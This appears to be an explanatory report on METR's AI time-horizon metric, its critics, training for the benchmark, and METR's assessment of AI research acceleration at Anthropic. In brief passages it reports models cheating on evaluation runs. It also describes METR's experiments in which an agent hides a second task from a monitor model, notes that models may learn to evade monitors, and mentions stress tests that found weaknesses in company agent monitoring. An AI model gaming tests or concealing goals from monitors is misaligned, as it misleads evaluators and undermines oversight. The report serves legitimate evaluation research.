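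Six AI models then started from the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. METR estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, the cost of about 22 hours of human work.

This contest measures success by time, so the agents were not held back by difficulty in judging results. The two contributors said that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, but that many were not very original. Choosing what to try may need judgement even when a program can score the outcome. If so, training on tasks that a program can check might not help much with long research problems. But this is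 one contest, METR started the agents from a program that people had already improved many times, and newer models may do better.

### Horizons in other fields

METR first compared fields in July 2025, when it estimated horizons from other organizations' benchmarks. It found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR reports similar exponential trends across the fields it studied, though at very different levels. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

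A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings, so if the computer-use horizon keeps doubling every four months, it would reach today's software horizon in about two years and three months. That would make METR's slope useful well beyond programming. But the comparison relied on benchmarks, most of which also have answers that a program can check. If training on checkable tasks drove progress in both mathematics and software, their slopes would probably be similar.

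A time horizon may not make sense for some kinds of work. If success does not fall as tasks get longer, no particular length marks the point where an agent starts to fail. OpenAI's benchmark SWE-Lancer consists of paid freelance software jobs, and the price of a job should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs. Yet OpenAI found that models were no more likely to succeed on cheap jobs than on expensive ones. Kwa discusses this result in his note for METR but still doesn't know the reason for it.

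Kwa also mentions that the slope could be biased because benchmark designers mostly write tasks that current models can't do but may manage in one or two years. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but designers who look for tasks just out of reach may leave out work on which progress is slow. A suite built this way would show faster growth than a random sample of people's work, even if no developer had trained for it.

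### Code that passes its tests

Agents do substantially worse when people judge all of their work than when a program checks one aspect of it. METR tested this in August 2025 by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automated tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to use. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and code that was hard to maintain.

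Where the code had passed, METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to make it acceptable, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. So the agent had done useful work, even though a strict reviewer would have scored it zero.

In a March 2026 follow-up, METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review AI solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. METR's estimate allows for maintainers sometimes rejecting good human work too. Human contributors can normally respond to criticism, but the agents had no chance to.

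The follow-up covered models from mid-2024 to late 2025, so METR could compare rates of progress as well as levels of performance. The share of solutions that maintainers would accept rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests. One would expect this if developers were training models to satisfy automatic checks. But METR treated the difference in pace as only suggestive because it had few reviewers and few models.

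### METR's trial with experienced developers

Success rates don't measure whether an AI system saves people time. METR tested this directly in early 2025, in a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* presents this result alongside the steep growth in horizons.

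At the time, METR's chart gave the best models a horizon of about an hour. Much of the apparent conflict between that figure and the slowdown disappears when task length is measured in the same people's time. If contractors take five to 18 times as long as maintainers, as in the small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, an hour of a contractor's work is only three to 12 minutes of a maintainer's. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take someone three to 12 minutes could easily slow that person down.

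METR repeated the trial with newer AI tools, and the data suggested a speedup. But by February 2026 METR no longer trusted the design because, according to its progress report, developers were leaving some work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up. For example, if AI halved the time for half of a developer's tasks and did nothing for the rest, it would cut the total time by a quarter. But if the developer submitted only the rest, the trial would find no effect.

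Many developers had also started to run several agents at once. Someone who supervises three one-hour tasks at the same time finishes all three in an hour, but a record of the time spent on each shows no saving. METR is now exploring other methods, such as using software to analyse coding agents' transcripts. Because of these changes, METR can't infer a trend by comparing the 19% slowdown with the later results.

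### Success rates at OpenAI

The best evidence on whether the gap is growing comes from OpenAI, which has published agents' success rates on its own staff's work. In September 2026 it gave monthly figures for January to July, and in November it published a longer series with a revised method. OpenAI reports that from March to October, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

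Both the task lengths and the success rates are estimates. A task's length is the amount of human work OpenAI thinks it would require. OpenAI's sample also changes with what staff ask agents to do. As agents improve, staff may give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. Staff may also learn what agents are good at and choose tasks that suit them, which would exaggerate the progress.

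Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Programming is the most obvious use of training on checkable tasks, yet this kind of programming had the lowest success rate, so the results don't divide simply into checkable work and work that needs judgement. Task length may explain some of the variation, because a request to watch a training run may take a person much less time than a change to a large system.

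Agents can be useful even with success rates this low. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Researchers may be overestimating how much the agents help, since developers in METR's trial thought AI was helping them while it slowed them down. But the heavy use at least shows that researchers find an agent worth trying even when it fails more than half the time.

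### Naam's comparison

The sharpest criticism based on these data comes from Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He used the companies' figures to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, the latter from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini Argon model. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

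Naam compared these values with the models' expected 80% horizons on METR's chart, based on their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He concluded that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing rapidly.

He also found that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. That figure combines two errors. *AI 2027* predicted faster growth than METR later measured, and it used METR's scale, though it warned that real-world times could differ considerably. Only the second error concerns how well the suite represents real work.

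#### Familiar staff and outside contractors

Some of the 33-fold gap comes from basing task lengths on the speeds of different people. Naam accepts that an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's baseliners. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long its own researchers take, a 16-minute task for them might take a contractor more than two and a half hours. The next table shows Naam's gaps divided by the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

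| How much longer a contractor takes | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Remaining gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| 10 times | 3.3-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 18 times | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |

If the lengths refer to a typical skilled person instead, little or none of this correction applies. In addition, the maintainers in the experiment worked on METR's code, not OpenAI's.

A difference in familiarity would have little effect on the slope, much as the errors in human times that ErnestScribbler tested barely changed the doubling time. But the contractors' disadvantage may well be smaller on long tasks, because a newcomer has to learn a project only once and can then work on it for weeks. The gap would then narrow as horizons grew.

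#### Vague requests

METR writes its tasks so that a stranger can understand them. Lee points out that in an office it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals can change during a project, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. An agent that does what someone asked can still fail because the person wanted something else.

The 80% horizon is especially sensitive to such failures. If 15% of requests are too vague or faulty for any agent to satisfy, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, with a typical slope of 0.65, that cuts the 80% horizon to less than a quarter of its length. If 20% of requests are impossible to satisfy, the agent has no 80% horizon.

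If the share of hopeless requests stays the same, so does the gap, but a small change in the share can look like a change in the pace of AI progress. With the same slope, an increase from 10% to 15% halves the 80% horizon, which cancels four months of progress. Such an increase is plausible if staff give agents more ambitious and less clearly defined work as their trust in them grows. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with such failures, and he says the uncertainty about it doesn't change his overall conclusions much. That uncertainty still makes a precise growth rate hard to believe.

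#### The comparison horizons

The horizons Naam uses for comparison were not measured. His ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 8 hours 50 minutes for OpenAI's model and a little over six hours for Google's. The longest 80% horizon on the version of METR's chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. If he had used four hours, the gap at OpenAI would be 15-fold instead of 33-fold, though OpenAI probably had better models than Mythos Preview by October.

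He converts index scores to hours using the five-point rule of thumb, which is based on METR's older measurements. Those measurements are also uncertain. The alternative curves Barry tried in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) could lengthen the 80% horizons and so widen the gap. The comparison also assumes that the rule still holds for models well above the range in which METR established it. If horizons on the suite grew more slowly than the index implies, the calculated gap would widen even though no measured gap had changed.

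### Is the gap growing?

Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing. Only OpenAI's series can, and the result depends on which success rate one chooses.

METR's curve can predict how much OpenAI's success rates should have risen. With a slope of 0.65, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of a given length by about 1.9. In the seven months from March to October, the horizon would double once at the seven-month pace and 1.75 times at the four-month pace.

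| Task length | March | October | Predicted, doubling every 7 months | Predicted, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 36% | 48% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22% | 32% |

Agents at OpenAI therefore improved on these tasks about as fast as the four-month trend implies. If training had helped only with tasks like METR's, the success rates should have risen much more slowly.

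The 80% horizon behaves very differently. A curve through the two success rates for each month, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale), gives these rough values:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The October value happens to match Naam's adjusted figure. The two horizons grow at such different rates because success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, an effect Kwa had warned about. The 80% horizon is also far below the two-hour tasks the calculation depends on, so success rates for short tasks are better evidence. Naam's conclusion rests on the four months from June to October, when one new model or a change in what staff asked for could make a large difference.

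A slow rise in the 80% horizon could still be real, because agents might be learning to finish more long tasks while continuing to fail a fair number of short ones. That would disappoint someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. It would also be a different problem from developers training for the suite, because the 50% horizon on the same work more than doubled.

One can also compare the 50% horizons from OpenAI's data with METR's measurements of OpenAI's models. Under its usual rule, METR put GPT-5.4's horizon at 5.7 hours in the spring, and the TH2 result for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, or a working week. METR's figure would then have been about seven times the one from OpenAI's data in March and 18 times in October, which supports Naam. But the suite changed in between, OpenAI's staff may have used unreleased models, and the source for the GPT-5.4 figure is weak. If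 runs in which GPT-5.4 cheated count as successes, its horizon is 13 hours, and METR's figure was already 15 times the other in March.

Newsroom America mentions that OpenAI reported worse results on employees' tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. There is strong evidence that the gap is large, but the evidence that it is growing comes mainly from METR's small study of maintainers and seven months of estimates from one company, and part of OpenAI's data points the other way.

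The difference shifts forecasts by about six years. From 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents must double 4.9 times before they succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours. They would reach that point in June 2028 if the gap stays constant and horizons double every four months, but in the middle of 2034 if the 80% horizon keeps doubling every 19 months.

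## What evaluators do to keep the metric from becoming a target

METR has taken some steps to make the time horizon harder for companies to raise without building a better agent, and to give them less reason to compete over it. It has also begun to judge risk from other kinds of evidence.

### Private tasks

The crudest way to inflate a horizon would be to put METR's tasks and their solutions into a model's training data. METR makes this difficult by keeping most of its tasks private. It has published about 15% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, including all five from RE-Bench. It has also published short descriptions of its HCAST tasks, its raw results, and the code that calculates horizons from those results, so outsiders can recalculate a horizon without seeing the tasks.

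A task is harder to hide from the company whose model attempts it. The model usually runs on its developer's computers or, if it is open-source, on a hosting company's. METR has to send the instructions to those computers, and whoever runs them could save the instructions and everything the agent did. For private tasks, METR therefore requires "zero data retention", which means the provider keeps no copy. It mentions this rule when explaining how it chooses hosts for open-source models.

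OpenAI must have kept some of METR's traffic in 2025, since it could run a METR classifier on past queries to o3. Those queries may have come from public tasks. Even a developer with a complete record would often lack the scoring program, so it could not easily tell which attempts had succeeded.

Barry compared the public tasks with the private ones and found little sign so far that models have memorized even the public tasks.

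METR also has to avoid inflating its own measurements. If it tried several scaffolds on the test tasks and kept the one with the best result, it would partly be selecting for luck. If four equally good scaffolds gave horizons that differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling, the highest would be about 20% too long on average. METR avoids this by choosing the scaffold on a small, separate set of practice tasks. It also reviews suspicious runs for attempts by the model to cheat, which can inflate the horizon too.

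### Why private tasks don't prevent training for the test

Keeping tasks private does not solve the problem Kwa raised in his January 2026 note for METR, that anything a program can grade can also become a training environment. A task in METR's suite consists of a computer for the agent to work on, written instructions and a program that scores the result. Reinforcement learning needs the same parts and uses the score as the reward. A developer can therefore train for the suite without seeing METR's tasks, by writing or buying other tasks on the same subjects.

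Developers can probably make such tasks more cheaply than METR can. Kwa calls both building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive", but developers don't need to time people on training tasks, because they only have to know whether the agent succeeded.

If a developer trained its model on 1,000 cybersecurity contests of its own, the model would improve on METR's public and private contests alike, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the training.

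METR could make this kind of training less effective by having people judge the results, as it did in some of the tests it published alongside TH2. But a full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, so if a reviewer needed an hour for each, reviewing one model would take half a working year. Replacing the suite, as METR has done twice, makes training on specific old tasks less useful, but developers can still train for the new kinds of task as long as a program can score them.

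### Making the chart less of a contest

The METR author who defended the chart in the forum discussion listed several choices meant to limit hype. METR publishes no leaderboard and doesn't colour the models by company. The original paper discusses risks in several sections, and METR has added caveats and follow-up studies. The author also listed keeping tasks private, but said METR does this largely to protect the benchmark's integrity.

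The presentation choices might discourage companies from redirecting effort to long tasks just to win a public race, but they are weak protection because the chart names every model. Anyone who knows which company makes each model can compare the companies, and journalists readily do. Transformer, for example, placed GPT-5.6 Sol behind Claude Mythos Preview.

METR also skips some releases, which makes the chart less dependable as a scoreboard because a company cannot count on its new model being included. In May 2026, for example, METR's page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR attributes the gaps to limited capacity, not to a wish to discourage competition, and gives priority to tests that help it assess the risks of AI acting on its own. The gaps may become rarer, since METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71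 million in six months.

None of this prevents companies from planning to match the trend line. They need only the doubling time to do that, and METR publishes it so that people can make forecasts.

### Publishing less

The METR author also considered stronger measures: releasing numbers less often, publicising them less or making a worse benchmark. None appealed to the author in the current environment, though they might later. The author's main reason was that the public has more to learn from the chart than companies do. Companies can also run similar tests in private, so withholding the results would mostly deprive everyone else of the information.

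Publishing less often would probably have little effect on the forecast. METR added new models to its page 15 times between March 2025 and May 2026, or about once a month. Publishing two batches a year would give companies less publicity at each release. But investors could still draw the same trend line, and the newest public figure would sometimes be six months out of date.

Less publicity could reduce the chart's influence on investors, but it would leave policymakers less well informed. A worse benchmark might attract less attention, but METR would have to use it for its own risk assessments. These options therefore make the most sense if METR can keep good measurements for its own assessments and still warn governments when it matters. The public would then have to trust METR's warnings without seeing the numbers.

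### Targets that would do good

The former contributor to METR's suite who thinks the chart speeds up AI proposes that organisations like METR shift effort from measuring general capabilities to tests that imply a view of how AI should develop. The contributor's example is monitorability, which is how easily an overseer can notice what an agent is doing. If companies competed for high scores on a monitorability test, their agents might become easier to supervise.

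METR already studies how well one model can monitor another. In early experiments it described in February 2026, an agent could pursue a second task alongside one from HCAST, and a monitor model reviewed the agent's actions and tried to detect the second task. METR measured how detection depended on the relative strength of the two models, and how much it helped to show the monitor the agent's written reasoning.

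Monitorability scores can also become unreliable if developers train for them. A developer could train an agent to reveal the kinds of hidden task that appear in the test but leave it able to conceal others. Training a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning could have the same effect. METR (2026) praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because avoiding such training reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. METR added that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether later models are just getting better at evading monitors, because establishing that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

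Monitorability tests also can't show how soon agents will be able to do serious harm unmonitored, so governments would still need some measure of capability. The contributor is asking for a different balance of work, not an end to capability testing, and considers almost all of METR's other work very helpful.

METR has already moved some way in this direction. In March and October 2026 it published stress tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Investigators spent three weeks at each company and found new vulnerabilities in both systems. To do well in the next such test, a company has to fix weaknesses, although it might fix only those that the investigators are likely to look for.

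### Several kinds of evidence

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess risk for each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, using capability tests, extrapolation, real-world effects and information from the companies. A developer can train a model to do well on one test more easily than it can influence all of this evidence.

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 shows how this changes the testing of a single model. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and another used a set of rated arguments to test reasoning about conceptual arguments.

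These tasks are closer than a horizon in hours to the question METR wanted to answer, because an agent that speeds up the training of a language model has done a small piece of AI research. As The Decoder explains of the earlier speedrun trial, the result also shows how much an agent improved the program, not only whether it did.

But five tasks are not necessarily harder to train for than 228. The speedrun is public and a program can measure the result, so a developer could use it as a training environment in the way Kwa describes. The tasks also have no common unit. METR can repeat them on later models, but it can't combine the results into a trend like the one for time horizons without further assumptions.

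### The assessment of Anthropic

METR went much further in a second project, which tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to thezvi, they conducted about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, and records of the code employees had written.

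In this assessment, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast (1.3 to three times) as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-defined tasks. The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae reports METR's estimate that the use of AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, which METR considers very uncertain.

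This approach avoids some weaknesses of the time horizon. A company could not make its progress look faster just by training a model on tasks like METR's, because its figures for computing power and its researchers' accounts would also have to be consistent with faster progress. According to thezvi, METR's staff also had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not looking for evidence to confirm an existing belief.

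The central estimate still depends on Anthropic's index, and METR acknowledges that the index may overstate the improvement because it focuses on easily verified tasks. If training on such tasks inflates time horizons, it can inflate the index too.

The other evidence can also be wrong. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, its wording and the general difficulty of getting reliable answers to such questions.

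### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was removed. The researchers write that they could freely publish their main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

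Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. His argument resembles the critics' objection to the time horizon chart, that publishing information about progress can speed it up. His is more convincing, because an explanation of what makes research faster is much more useful to a rival than a trend line. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the details secret, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text would have helped competitors.

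Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the information redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was important to its conclusions. That pilot examined risks from agents inside the companies, not what was making the companies' research faster.

thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress did not change apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, but thinks the results of unreleased models make that argument untenable. Including those results raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders cannot test the three recent unreleased models listed by The Indian Express, whose training runs finished between July and October.

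A disagreement about Anthropic's safety policy shows why this is a problem. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. After METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If research is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone makes it only about 1.8 times as fast. METR's range is far too wide to settle whether Anthropic has crossed such a threshold, and outsiders lack the evidence to narrow it.

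### Harder to extrapolate

A direct estimate of acceleration is also harder to use for forecasts than the time horizon. The assessment gives a change of pace at one company over one year, while the time horizon gives a level and a doubling time, measured in the same way for models from many companies. To forecast horizons from the assessment, one has to assume a starting pace and a fixed relationship between the index and task length. The table assumes that horizons doubled every four months at Anthropic's earlier pace, and that each doubling still requires the same gain on the index.

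| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Doubling time | Growth in the horizon over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.1 months | 15-fold |
| 2 times | 2 months | 64-fold |
| 3 times | 1.3 months | 512-fold |

Forecasts based on METR's range differ by a factor of 34 after one year. The 3.6-month doubling time from TH2 implies about tenfold growth over that year. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of the TH2 update that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

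The deeper assessments also depend on cooperation. METR can test a public model without permission, but it can't interview a company's staff or read its internal data unless the company agrees. A company that disliked the result could refuse the next request, so a regular series of these assessments would be easier to interrupt than a series of time horizons. It would also be slower, since assessing one company took 11 weeks and measuring a time horizon takes one or two.

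METR therefore has good reasons to keep both the time horizon and its assessment of Anthropic. Outsiders can recalculate the time horizon and extend its trend, which is valuable even though developers can train for the metric. The assessment can reveal an acceleration that public models don't yet show, but only to people willing to trust METR. thezvi endorses a possible remedy, the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Investigators could then read the full report of about 100 pages and check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details that Anthropic wants to protect.
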